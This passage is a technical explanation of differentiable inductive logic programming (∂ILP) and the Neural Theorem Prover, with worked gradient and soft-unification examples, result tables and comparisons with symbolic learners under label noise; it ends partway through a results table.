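Pair A is correct. The recursive rule in pair B needs a p-step from X to Y and a q-connection from Y back to X. The chain has no such connection, so pair B derives only the three direct links.

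Let pair A have weight 0 and pair B have weight 0.405. Since e⁰ = 1 and e^0.405 = 1.5, softmax gives pair A a probability of 1/2.5 = 0.4 and pair B a probability of 0.6. Three rounds produce these values:

| Atoms | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q(a, b), q(b, c), q(c, d) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q(a, c), q(b, d) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1 |
| q(a, d) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| the ten negative examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

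Both pairs derive the direct links, so those reach 1 in round 1. Only pair A derives q(a, c), which receives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 in round 2. Pair A derives it again in round 3, and the probabilistic sum gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64. The value of q(a, d) depends on q(b, d), which is 0.4 after round 2, so q(a, d) receives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in round 3.

The thirteen atoms with exact predictions add nothing to the loss. The atoms q(a, c) and q(b, d) each add −ln 0.64 = 0.446, and q(a, d) adds −ln 0.16 = 1.833. The average over all sixteen examples is 2.725/16 = 0.170.

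To find the gradient, write w for the probability of pair A. The two-step atoms have the value 1 − (1 − w)² and the three-step atom has the value w², so the loss is

L = [−2 ln(1 − (1 − w)²) − ln(w²)] / 16

At w = 0.4, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is (−3.75 − 5)/16 = −0.547. Through the softmax, the derivative of w is w(1 − w) = 0.24 with respect to the weight of pair A and −0.24 with respect to the weight of pair B. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss is −0.131 with respect to the weight of pair A and +0.131 with respect to the weight of pair B.

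Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 therefore raises the weight of pair A from 0 to 0.066 and lowers the weight of pair B from 0.405 to 0.339. The probability w of pair A rises from 0.40 to 0.43, the values of the two-step atoms rise to 0.68, the value of the three-step atom rises to 0.19, and the loss falls from 0.170 to 0.154. Further steps continue to raise w, because the loss decreases as w increases toward 1.

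Negative examples penalize pairs that derive false atoms. Suppose that a pair containing rule 7, q(X, Y) ← p(Y, X), p(Y, X), had a probability of 0.1. It would derive the false atom q(b, a) in each of the three rounds, raising the atom's value from 0.1 to 0.19 and then to 0.271. The atom would add −ln(1 − 0.271) = 0.316 to the total before averaging, three times what a single round would add. Counting the same evidence repeatedly makes the values unreliable as probabilities, but it also increases the penalty on a rule that is wrong from the first round.

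The gradient has the same form with all 464 pairs. Within a single round, the derivative of an atom's average b with respect to a pair's weight is P × (c − b), where P is the pair's probability and c is the value that the pair alone would give the atom. If the atom should be true, training raises the weight of every pair whose c is above b. But the derivative is proportional to P, so it is small for a pair with a probability of 0.002, even if that pair is the correct one. Evans and Grefenstette use RMSProp, a form of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's derivatives, so weights with small derivatives still move.

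Training runs for 6,000 steps. At each step the program uses a random subset of the examples, because the randomness helps training escape local minima. Where possible, it also switches between sets of background facts, such as two different graphs, so that a rule that fits one by accident fails on the other.

### Reading off a program

After training, the program applies softmax to the final weights and keeps every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold Evans and Grefenstette describe as arbitrary. They also compute the entropy of the distribution, which is zero if one pair of rules has all the probability and greatest if all pairs are equally likely. On tasks with exact facts and correct labels, the entropy reached zero unless training got stuck, so any threshold would have selected the same rules.

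The threshold matters if the probability remains divided between pairs. Stopping after the single step above would leave the two pairs at 0.43 and 0.57, and both would pass. The resulting program would contain the two correct rules and q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), q(Y, X). The extra rule is harmless here because anything it derives already follows from p(X, Y). However, a pair with probability 0.15 that contains rule 7 would also pass, and the program would then treat q(b, a) as true, although the trained model gives it only 1 − 0.85³ = 0.39.

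On the other hand, a written program can be safer than the weighted model over long computations. Softmax gives every pair a probability above zero. If rule 7 were left with a total probability of 0.001, q(b, a) would have the value 0.003 after three rounds, 0.10 after 100 and 0.63 after 1,000. The threshold removes the rule, and the remaining program gives the same answer however long it runs.

### Earlier networks for forward chaining

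Neural networks that carry out forward chaining are older than ∂ILP. For rules without variables, the network has an input unit and an output unit for each atom, and each rule has a hidden unit that switches on when the rule's body is true. Connecting the outputs back to the inputs lets the network repeat a round of forward chaining. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, show that networks can compute such programs and can approximate programs with variables. Variables are harder in their setting because function symbols can produce infinitely many atoms, while a network has only finitely many units.

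Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr had proved the main result of this kind in 1999. They numbered the atoms and encoded a set of true atoms as a number by adding 4⁻ⁿ for each atom n in the set. For example, the set of atoms 1 and 3 becomes 1/4 + 1/64 = 0.265625. Powers of 2 would not work, because atom 1 alone would have the same code as all the later atoms together. A round of forward chaining then turns one number into another. For programs in a certain class, this is a continuous function, and a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a suitable domain as closely as desired. Repeatedly feeding such a network's output back in as its input gives results that approach the full set of conclusions.

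The proof did not lead to a practical learner. It shows that a suitable network exists but not how to build it, and Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007), in *Connectionist Model Generation*, call the result "purely theoretical". The encoding also needs unlimited precision. A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 27 atoms at two digits each, and even the four-point chain has 32 atoms. The programs must also be acyclic, meaning that their atoms can be ranked so that each is above all the atoms from which a rule could derive it. Transitive closure is not acyclic, because replacing both X and Z with a, and Y with d, turns its recursive rule into q(a, d) ← p(a, a), q(a, d), which would require q(a, d) to rank above itself.

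Bader and colleagues solved the precision problem by spreading the code over several numbers, and built a version that learns. Their construction uses one hidden unit for every possible set of the atoms it considers, which would mean 2³², or about 4 billion, for the chain. Training can use fewer units by adding them where the error is high and removing those that contribute little. They tested it on one small program that defines odd and even numbers. From five random starting points, the trained network settled close to the correct set of conclusions within six rounds. But each unit responds to particular sets of atoms and does not represent a general rule, and they call extracting rules with variables "a very open issue". ∂ILP avoids this problem because each of its weights belongs to a pair of rules that a person can read from the start. A 2010 network by Guillame-Bert, Broda and Garcez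 came closer to this design, according to Evans and Grefenstette, but could learn only a single non-recursive rule.

*Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) supplies the construction that the 1999 proof lacked, at least for a fixed, finite list of atoms. It gives explicit formulas for the weights of a differentiable network that reproduces forward chaining for any program of if-then rules without variables. The network adds the values of the atoms in a rule's body, rather than multiplying them, and compares the sum with a threshold. For a body of two atoms, the threshold is 1.5, and a steep S-shaped function turns a sum of 2 into 0.993 and a sum of 1 into 0.007. In tests on programs with 33 to 504 atoms, the network made no errors in 2,000 cases.

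The S-shaped function never reaches zero, so false atoms gain a little value in every round, just as they do in ∂ILP when a wrong pair keeps some probability. The guarantee therefore holds only for a limited number of rounds, although the limit is at least 360,000 if no atom is the head of more than ten rules. These weights come from an existing program, and Mejri points out that gradient descent may fail to find them from examples.

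## What differentiable ILP learned and how it handled noise

Evans and Grefenstette first tested ∂ILP on 20 tasks with exact facts and correct labels. Six are about arithmetic, two about lists, six about family trees and six about graphs. All are small because ∂ILP needs too much memory to run on the larger datasets common in ILP research. In the Father task, for example, the only two positive examples are that Louis VII is the father of Philip II and that Henry VIII is the father of Elizabeth I. From these and some facts about husbands, mothers, brothers and aunts, ∂ILP learned that X is the father of Y if X is the husband of Y's mother.

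For each task, Evans and Grefenstette trained 200 models from different random starting weights for 6,000 steps each, then tested them on new background facts. A run counted as a success if its mean squared error was below 0.0001. One completely wrong answer among 100 atoms would give an error of 0.01, so a successful run had to get practically every answer right.

### Three learned programs

Two of the tasks ask for the even numbers. In one, the template provides an invented predicate with two arguments, and ∂ILP found the program with succ2 from the even-numbers example above. Training used the numbers 0 to 10, and testing used larger ones. In the other task, the invented predicate has one argument, and it came to mean "odd":

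```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← odd(Y), succ(Y, X)
odd(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y, X)
```

(The predicate names here are for readability. ∂ILP calls its invented predicates pred1, pred2 and so on.) Training succeeded from every starting point with the one-argument predicate, but from only 48.5% of them with the two-argument one, so whoever writes the template strongly influences the result.

The Cyclic task asks which points of a graph lie on a cycle. Training used two graphs, and testing used a third. One solution was:

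```
cyclic(X) ← path(X, X)
path(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y)
path(X, Y) ← path(X, Z), path(Z, Y)
```

Here the invented predicate, "path", is recursive. The last rule joins two paths, so the maximum path length can double each round, from one edge to two and then four. If a leads to b, b to c and c back to a, forward chaining derives path(a, a) in round 3 and cyclic(a) in round 4.

Fizz comes from a children's counting game in which players say "Fizz" for multiples of 3 and "Buzz" for multiples of 5. Training used only the numbers 0 to 6, and one solution was:

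```
fizz(X) ← zero(X)
fizz(X) ← fizz(Y), plus3(Y, X)
plus3(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), plus2(Z, Y)
plus2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

Round 1 derives fizz(0) and the plus2 pairs, round 2 the plus3 pairs, round 3 fizz(3) and round 4 fizz(6). With more numbers in the background facts and more rounds, the program also derives fizz(9), fizz(12) and so on.

These programs work outside the training range because their rules cannot contain particular numbers. A rule that leads from 3 to 6 must also lead from 6 to 9. An ordinary neural network has no such restriction. Joel Grus, a programmer, trained one on the numbers 100 to 1,024, and it never learned to handle the numbers below 100. However, his network also had less help, since it received neither the successor relation nor a template with two invented predicates.

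A general rule can fit the training examples and still be wrong. Evans and Grefenstette trained on the Buzz task using the numbers 0 to 9, of which only 0 and 5 are positive examples, and supplied plus2 and plus3 from the Fizz solution as background facts. The correct program invents plus5 and applies it recursively. But any template that allows the recursive rule also allows buzz(X) ← zero(Y), plus5(Y, X), which gives the right answers up to 9 and fails at 10.

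For failed runs, Evans and Grefenstette propose training perhaps 100 times and keeping the model with the lowest training loss. If 10% of runs succeed, the chance that all 100 fail is only about 1 in 40,000. But on Buzz, selecting by training loss cannot separate the correct program from the one that fails at 10. The method is safer for Fizz, where the same shortcut would fail at 6 and so raise the training loss.

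### How often training succeeded

∂ILP succeeded from every starting point on 11 tasks and from more than 90% of them on four others. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on the five harder tasks and some of the rest, for ∂ILP and three variants. Two variants replace the product with another t-norm, and the third keeps the product but merges each round's conclusions with the earlier ones by taking the maximum.

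| Task | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Merging by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even/odd | 100.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 34.0 |
| Even/succ2 | 48.5 | 28.0 | 6.0 | 20.5 |
| Fizz | 10.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Buzz | 14.0 | 35.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 59.0 | 6.0 | 82.0 |
| Grandparent | 96.5 | 61.0 | 0.0 | 96.5 |
| Uncle | 70.0 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| Adjacent to a red point | 50.5 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 42.0 |
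| Cyclic | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Mean of all 20 tasks | 83.6 | 73.9 | 46.2 | 76.9 |

Eight of the 20 tasks were so easy that all four versions always succeeded. Łukasiewicz did badly on the others, as expected from its frequent zero gradients, and failed in all 200 runs on five of them.

Evans and Grefenstette write that the product t-norm "consistently out-performed" the others, but on Buzz the Gödel version succeeded in 35% of runs and the product in 14%. In a separate discussion of Buzz, they give ∂ILP's success rate as 30% and do not explain the difference. If 30% is correct, Gödel leads by only five percentage points. All four versions used the same learning rate and starting distribution, so tuning each separately might change the gaps.

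### The comparison with Metagol

Evans and Grefenstette also ran Metagol, a symbolic ILP system, on the 20 tasks, with a 24-hour limit for each system. Metagol solved 17 and ∂ILP solved all 20. Metagol failed on Connectedness, Cyclic and Relatedness (whether a chain of parent links in either direction connects two people). Each time, the combination of a recursive template and a cycle in the data sent it into an infinite loop. Naive backward chaining has the same weakness, so these failures come more from how Metagol proves atoms than from how well it can search for rules.

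The score also overstates ∂ILP's performance, because a task such as Fizz counts as solved even though 90% of runs failed. Metagol's search does not depend on random starting weights. Metagol can also solve some problems that ∂ILP cannot, including a chess task that needs predicates with three arguments.

Evans and Grefenstette caution that ∂ILP and Metagol are difficult to compare directly because they receive different templates. To learn the even numbers, Metagol receives the template P(A) ← Q(B, A), P(B), which fixes the position of every variable and the form of the recursion. ∂ILP's template leaves both open, which made its task harder in this respect.

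### Training with wrong labels

∂ILP can tolerate some wrong labels because it minimises an average loss and does not have to satisfy every example. Evans and Grefenstette tested this on six of the 20 tasks by moving a randomly chosen share of the examples between the positive and negative sets before training and leaving them there throughout. The table gives the mean squared test error. Predicting 0.5 for every atom would give an error of 0.25.

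| Wrong labels | Predecessor | Less than | Member | Son | Connectedness | Undirected edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.425 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.032 |
| 40% | 0.629 | 0.276 | 0.127 | 0.455 | 0.326 | 0.134 |
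| 90% | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.182 | 0.504 | 0.833 | 0.499 |

When 10% of the labels are wrong, the error is zero to three decimal places on four tasks, although Evans and Grefenstette count five perfect answers. With 20% wrong, the error ranges from 0.005 to 0.171. With 30% wrong, the results for Predecessor and Son are worse than always guessing 0.5.

Mislabelling 10% of the examples can make most of the positive labels wrong. The predecessor task has 100 examples, of which 9 are positive. Ten wrong labels would typically turn one positive example into a negative and nine negatives into positives, leaving 17 examples labelled positive, 9 of them wrongly. The correct rule still fits best, because it disagrees with only 10 labels, while a program that derives nothing disagrees with 17. With 30% wrong labels, the figures are 30 and 33, so the correct rule has a much smaller advantage.

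∂ILP solves all six tasks from every starting point when the labels are correct. Son, the only one that needs an invented predicate, is the first to show a clear rise in error, though this may be partly because it has just three correct positive examples. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how ∂ILP handles noise in harder tasks such as Fizz.

### Symbolic learners with wrong labels

Evans and Grefenstette claim that traditional ILP fails when labels are wrong, but they did not run a symbolic system on their mislabelled data. The claim is true of Metagol, which accepts only programs that agree with every example. In an experiment in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, a learner that discarded every program that conflicted with a label had none left in any run once 5% of the labels were wrong.

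But most symbolic learners are not so strict. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) cites noise-tolerant systems going back to FOIL.

In *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, Law, Russo and Broda (2018) tried to refute the claim using the same data. Their system, ILASP3, learns answer set programs, which extend ordinary rules with negation, choices and constraints. Each example has a penalty, and ILASP3 finds the program with the lowest sum of its length and the penalties for the examples it gets wrong.

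Evans and Grefenstette supplied the data for all six tasks except Son. Positive examples were much rarer than negative ones, so Law and colleagues balanced the two by penalizing errors on positives more heavily. With correct labels on Predecessor, for example, the penalty would be 91 for missing a positive example and 9 for deriving a negative one, so missing all 9 positives would carry the same total penalty as deriving all 91 negatives.

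On most of the five tasks, ILASP3 and ∂ILP had similar errors with up to 40% wrong labels. Above 50%, ILASP3's error approached 100% on some tasks, whereas ∂ILP's error on Member was 0.182 with 90% wrong labels. Law and colleagues argue that ∂ILP's lower error here is not an advantage, because a good learner should learn the opposite relation when most labels are wrong. ILASP3 did this on the "less than" task, where it learned "greater than or equal to". ∂ILP has no negation, so it probably could not express "not a member".

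At low levels of noise too, some of either system's robustness may come from its restrictions on rules, because a small set of possible rules contains few that could fit random errors. ILASP3 and ∂ILP also chose from different sets of rules, and the missing task is the one on which ∂ILP did worst with 10% and 20% wrong labels. Even so, the results show that tolerating wrong labels does not require gradient descent.

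Law and colleagues also tested their system on a harder problem, recognising Hamiltonian graphs, which have a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The solution needs recursion, choices and constraints. They trained on up to 200 small graphs, repeated each experiment 50 times, and tested each learned program on 1,000 new graphs. With enough training graphs, average accuracy was well over 90% even when 20% of the labels were wrong.

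Another test used noisy data from sixty people who had compared every pair among ten cars, some of them inconsistently. ILASP3 predicted 88.0% of withheld comparisons, against 72.9% for Aleph, an older ILP system, and 83.2% for a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier. Many of the withheld answers could be inferred from the training data, but ILASP3 still scored 86.3% when the test car did not appear in that data.

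ILASP3 lists every possible rule before it starts, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. Popper, a more recent system, avoids this by generating one program at a time, testing it, and using each failure to rule out others. For instance, if a program derives a negative example, every more general program will derive it too, so Popper skips them all. In the original version, one wrong label could rule out the correct program. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2022) introduced Noisy Popper, which relaxed how programs are ruled out. It handled noise better than the original but was slower.

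Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, went further with MaxSynth. It minimises a simple cost: the number of atoms in the program, counting heads and bodies, plus the number of training examples the program gets wrong. On Predecessor with ten wrong labels, the correct rule has two atoms and ten errors, so it costs 12. Learning nothing costs 17. MaxSynth could also add a rule to fit one wrong label, such as predecessor(0, 3):

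```
predecessor(X, Y) ← zero(X), succ(X, A), succ(A, B), succ(B, Y)
```

This would remove one error but add five atoms, raising the cost to 16. The cost function therefore discourages memorising noise.

MaxSynth can still skip many programs. The correct rule derives one atom mislabeled as negative, and so does any more general program. If such a program has 16 atoms or more, its size plus its errors will be at least 17, which is no better than learning nothing, so MaxSynth can ignore it. It then uses a solver to find which combination of the small non-recursive programs it has tested has the lowest total of size and errors, and evaluates recursive programs whole. Hocquette and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a program with the lowest possible total. In their experiments, which included drug design and game playing, MaxSynth coped with up to 30% wrong labels, and the new pruning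 rules cut learning times by as much as 99%.

According to Hocquette and colleagues, most older systems that tolerated noise struggled with recursion and did not invent predicates, while most newer systems that could do both could not tolerate noise. They name ∂ILP and Noisy Popper as the two notable exceptions, but add that both can learn only a small number of small rules. None of ∂ILP's six noise tests required both recursion and an invented predicate.

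Noise tolerance in symbolic ILP now depends largely on the choice of cost function. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) ran Popper with seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks. None was always best, but two did best overall: one that counts only training errors, and one like MaxSynth's that also counts program size. The one that also counts size struggled when there were few positive examples. In the Father task, which has two positive examples, learning nothing has a cost of 2, while the correct rule has three atoms and a cost of 3. MaxSynth would therefore learn nothing from data on which ∂ILP succeeds every time.

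Papers on differentiable systems still present noise tolerance as an advantage. *ANDRE* reports better rules and more stable training than earlier differentiable systems under moderate label noise. *GLIDR* (2025) makes the narrower claim that symbolic ILP often struggles with very large amounts of noisy background knowledge and with continuous data. The experiments with deliberately wrong labels do not test this claim, because they left the background facts correct.

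## Backward chaining with vectors in the Neural Theorem Prover

Rocktäschel and Riedel designed the NTP to fill gaps in knowledge bases, which are collections of facts such as "Belgium is in Europe" and "France borders Belgium". The NTP takes one query at a time, such as grandpa(abe, bart), and gives it a score between 0 and 1, whereas ∂ILP updates the value of every ground atom in each round.

The Neural Theorem Prover represents each predicate and constant as a vector. The vectors start at random values, and training adjusts them. Symbols that play similar roles should end up close together, such as grandpa and grandfather, or Lisa and Maggie, who have the same parents.

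In 2017, the usual tools for completing knowledge bases were link prediction models, which calculate a score for a fact directly from the embeddings of its predicate and its two constants. They make good use of similarity, but they don't chain facts together. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, can chain father(abe, homer) with parent(homer, bart), but it doesn't use similarity. Rocktäschel and Riedel wanted a system that could do both.

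### Comparing symbols by distance

Where Prolog checks whether two symbols are equal, the NTP calculates their similarity:

similarity(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖ / 2μ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and μ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Rocktäschel and Riedel set μ to 1/√2, which makes 2μ² equal to 1, so the similarity is e^(−‖a − b‖).

| Distance | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
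|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

A symbol is at distance 0 from itself, so an exact match has a similarity of 1. If all different symbols were far apart, the NTP would behave almost like Prolog. An earlier prototype, described in *Learning Knowledge Base Inference with Neural Theorem Provers* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2016), passed the dot product of vectors of length 1 through an S-shaped function, so two identical symbols had a similarity of only 0.73 and two opposite vectors still had 0.27.

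Researchers call this relaxed matching soft unification, though variables still receive exact bindings. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of matching `mother(an, bob)` with `parent(X, bob)`. The match binds `X` to the constant `an`, compares `bob` with itself, and compares `mother` with `parent`. Only the last comparison can lower the score.

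### The three modules

A partly finished proof consists of a substitution and a score. It starts with an empty substitution and a score of 1, and three modules extend it.

The unify module compares two atoms position by position. If it finds a variable, it adds a binding and leaves the score unchanged. If it finds two symbols, the new score is the smaller of the old score and the similarity between the two symbols. A proof that arrives with a score of 0.7 can therefore never end above 0.7. Unification fails outright only if the atoms have different numbers of arguments.

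The "or" and "and" modules are the two functions of ordinary backward chaining, with a score and a depth limit added. In outline:

```
or(query, depth, proof):
    for each rule "head ← body" (a fact is a rule with an empty body):
        and(body, depth, unify(head, query, proof))

and(body, depth, proof):
    if unification failed or depth = 0:  fail
    if the body is empty:  return the finished proof
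    for each proof p from or(first atom, depth − 1, proof):
        and(remaining atoms, depth, p)

score of a query = highest score of any finished proof
```

Before each call to "or", the program replaces the variables in the atom with their bindings. It uses the Gödel pair of operations, taking the minimum of the match scores within a proof and the maximum of the scores across proofs.

Rocktäschel and Riedel set the depth to 2 in all their experiments. The query has depth 2, and the atoms in a rule's body have depth 1. If the program used another rule to prove one of those atoms, the atoms in that second rule's body would have depth 0 and fail. Each proof can therefore use at most one rule, and every atom in the rule's body must match a fact.

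The modules run only once, before training, to build a neural network. The substitutions determine how its parts connect. The query's predicate and constants are inputs, so the same network can score any query with two arguments.

### One query in numbers

Suppose the knowledge base contains two facts and one rule:

```
fact 1:  parent(abe, homer)
fact 2:  parent(homer, bart)
rule:    grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
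```

Prolog cannot prove grandpa(abe, bart), because no rule or fact mentions grandpa. It could not prove grandfather(abe, bart) either, because no fact mentions father. For the NTP, suppose that training has produced these distances:

| Pair of symbols | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| grandpa, grandfather | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| father, parent | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| homer, bart | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| grandpa, parent | 1.0 | 0.37 |
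| abe, homer | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| abe, bart | 1.4 | 0.25 |

Unifying the query with the head of the rule binds X to abe and Y to bart, and lowers the score from 1 to 0.82. The first atom in the body is now father(abe, Z). Matching it with fact 1 binds Z to homer and lowers the score to 0.61, the similarity of father and parent. The second atom is now parent(homer, bart), which is exactly fact 2, so the score stays at 0.61.

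The NTP also considers every other way to match the atoms, which makes six proofs in total:

| Proof | Weakest match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 alone | grandpa, parent | 0.37 |
| Fact 2 alone | abe, homer | 0.30 |
| Rule with fact 1, then fact 2 | father, parent | 0.61 |
| Rule with fact 1, then fact 1 | homer, abe | 0.30 |
| Rule with fact 2, then fact 2 | abe, homer | 0.30 |
| Rule with fact 2, then fact 1 | bart, abe | 0.25 |

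The query's score of 0.61 comes from the sensible proof, whose worst match is the unification of father with parent. De Jong and Sha (2019) point out in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* that a training example changes only the two vectors in the worst match of the best proof, which here are the vectors for father and parent.

If the query is a true atom, its loss is −ln(e^(−0.5)) = 0.5, the same as the limiting distance, so the derivative with respect to that distance is 1, however far apart the vectors are. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the vectors for father and parent each 0.1 towards the other, which reduces their distance to 0.3 and raises the query's score to 0.74. After a second step their distance is 0.1, and the match between grandpa and grandfather becomes the weakest, at 0.82.

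However, father and parent don't mean the same thing. If the knowledge base also contains parent(mona, homer), where Mona is Homer's mother, the same reasoning gives grandpa(mona, bart) a score of 0.61. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't express that all fathers are parents but not all parents are fathers. If grandpa(mona, bart) is a negative training example, its loss is −ln(1 − 0.61), and the derivative with respect to the same distance is −1.54, so gradient descent moves the vectors for father and parent apart again. A fact such as father(abe, homer) would remove the conflict, because the correct proof would no longer depend on the similarity between father and parent.

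### Consequences of taking the minimum

Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, explains that taking the minimum similarity expresses the requirement that every match in a proof succeed. Multiplying the similarities would also express this, but Rocktäschel expected it to cause exploding gradients in long proofs. That concern seems misplaced for true atoms, because the negative logarithm of a product of e^(−distance) terms is the sum of the distances, and its derivative with respect to each distance would be 1.

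Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, criticise the minimum on two grounds. One is that it gives a gradient only to the weakest match. The other is that two logically equivalent programs can give a query different scores. Their example defines equality in two ways:

```
program A:  item(a)  item(b)  item(c)    same(X, X) ← item(X)
program B:  item(a)  item(b)  item(c)    same(a, a)  same(b, b)  same(c, c)
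```

Both programs derive the same atoms in ordinary logic. Suppose that a and b are at distance 1, and that c is halfway between them. In program A, the query same(a, b) scores 0.37, the similarity of a and b. In program B, the query can also match same(c, c), and it scores 0.61 because a and b are each only 0.5 from c.

Their system, DeepSoftLog, uses soft unification with exact probabilities instead. On a task of locating countries from their neighbours, its score fell from 97.67 to 23.73 out of 100 when they replaced exact probabilities with the minimum and maximum. The NTP scored 87.40 on the same task with the minimum and maximum, so these operations cannot fully explain the drop.

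### Learning rules through trainable predicates

Similarity alone can't capture every connection between relations. Suppose the query is child(bob, an) and the knowledge base contains mother(an, bob). The NTP compares arguments by position, so a direct match requires Bob and An to be similar. The rule child(X, Y) ← mother(Y, X) avoids this by swapping the arguments.

To let the NTP learn rules, a person supplies their shapes, for example:

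r(X, Y) ← s(X, Z), t(Z, Y)

The letters r, s and t stand for unknown predicates. Each has its own randomly initialised vector, and the prover uses the rule like any other. When the query is grandfather(abe, bart), the prover compares the vector for r with the vector for grandfather. If the query is true and this is the weakest match in its best proof, training moves the two vectors closer to each other. Rocktäschel and Riedel call a rule with such unknown predicates a parameterised rule. A template can also make two atoms share a predicate, as in r(X, Y) ← s(X, Z), s(Z, Y).

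∂ILP, by contrast, lists all the candidate rules and gives every pair a weight. One of the NTP's test datasets, Kinship, has 26 predicates, so the template with r, s and t covers 26³ = 17,576 possible rules. Instead of listing them, Rocktäschel and Riedel gave the NTP 20 copies of the template, and each copy could move towards any combination of predicates.

After training, the program replaces each unknown predicate with the nearest known one. Suppose that r is 0.1 from grandfather, s is 0.3 from father and t is 0.2 from parent. The three similarities are 0.90, 0.74 and 0.82, and the result is:

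```
0.74   grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
```

The number in front is the rule's confidence, which is the lowest of the three similarities. No proof that uses the rule can score higher than this, because s must match the predicate of some fact and no known predicate is closer to s than father. But confidence does not measure how often a rule is right. A false rule would have a confidence of 1 if its vectors coincided with those of known predicates.

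### Training on an incomplete knowledge base

A knowledge base normally lists only true facts, so the NTP needs another source of negative examples. For each known fact, the training program replaces the first constant, the second or both with randomly chosen ones, and keeps only atoms that are not in the knowledge base. For example, it might change father(abe, homer) to father(lisa, homer). Each training step uses 10 known facts and 40 newly generated corrupted atoms. Some corrupted atoms may be true facts missing from the knowledge base, so a few negative labels can be wrong.

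Another problem is that a query already in the knowledge base matches itself with a score of 1, so its loss is zero and there is nothing to learn. During training, the program therefore hides each fact while the NTP searches for a proof of it from the others. For example, when grandfather(abe, bart) is hidden, a rule about fathers and parents can receive a gradient.

The loss is the same cross-entropy as in ∂ILP, but summed instead of averaged. Training adjusts the vectors of all predicates and constants together with those of the parameterised rules.

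Learning is slow at first because the vectors are random. The best proof of a true fact may depend on an accidental similarity, and only the vectors in that proof's weakest match receive a gradient. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore trained a second version, NTPλ, jointly with the link prediction model ComplEx. Both models use the same vectors, and training minimises the sum of their losses. After training, only the prover makes predictions.

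ComplEx represents each symbol as a list of complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. At each position in the list, it multiplies the predicate's number by the first constant's number and by the conjugate of the second constant's number. The conjugate is the same number with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. ComplEx then adds up the real parts of the products and uses an S-shaped function to convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

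For example, suppose each list has only one number, with grandpa = i, abe = 1 and bart = i. For grandpa(abe, bart), the product is i × 1 × (−i) = 1, which becomes a score of 0.73. For grandpa(bart, abe), it is i × i × 1 = −1, which becomes 0.27. The model can therefore distinguish the two directions of a relation, unlike a plain similarity between the two constants. In general, each example also gives a gradient to the predicate and both constants, not just to the two symbols in the weakest match.

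### Results in 2017

Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the NTP on four small knowledge bases. Countries contains 244 countries, 23 subregions, 5 regions and 1,158 facts about locations and borders. Kinship describes family relations among the Alyawarra people of Australia and has 26 predicates, 104 constants and 10,686 facts. Nations has 56 two-place predicates, 14 constants and 2,565 facts. That total includes facts with one-place predicates, which Rocktäschel and Riedel removed because ComplEx cannot handle them. The medical dataset UMLS has 49 predicates, 135 constants and 6,529 facts.

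On Countries, the models had to find the regions of 20 test countries. The three versions of the task remove more and more facts:

| Task | What the training facts lack | A rule that can help |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The test countries' regions | locatedIn(X, Y) ← locatedIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y) |
| S2 | Their subregions as well | locatedIn(X, Y) ← neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y) |
| S3 | The regions of training countries next to a test or development country as well | locatedIn(X, Y) ← neighborOf(X, Z), neighborOf(Z, W), locatedIn(W, Y) |

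In S1, for example, the NTP can infer that France is in Europe because France is in Western Europe and Western Europe is in Europe. In S2, it has to infer this from the location of a neighbour such as Belgium. This rule is sometimes wrong because some neighbouring countries are in different regions.

The measure for Countries is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every true location ranks above every false one. With one correct region out of five, random guessing would score about 20. For the other datasets, Rocktäschel and Riedel held back 10% of the facts for testing and ranked each one against all its corrupted versions. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

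| Dataset and measure | ComplEx | NTP | NTPλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S1, area | 99.37 ± 0.4 | 90.83 ± 15.4 | 100.00 ± 0.0 |
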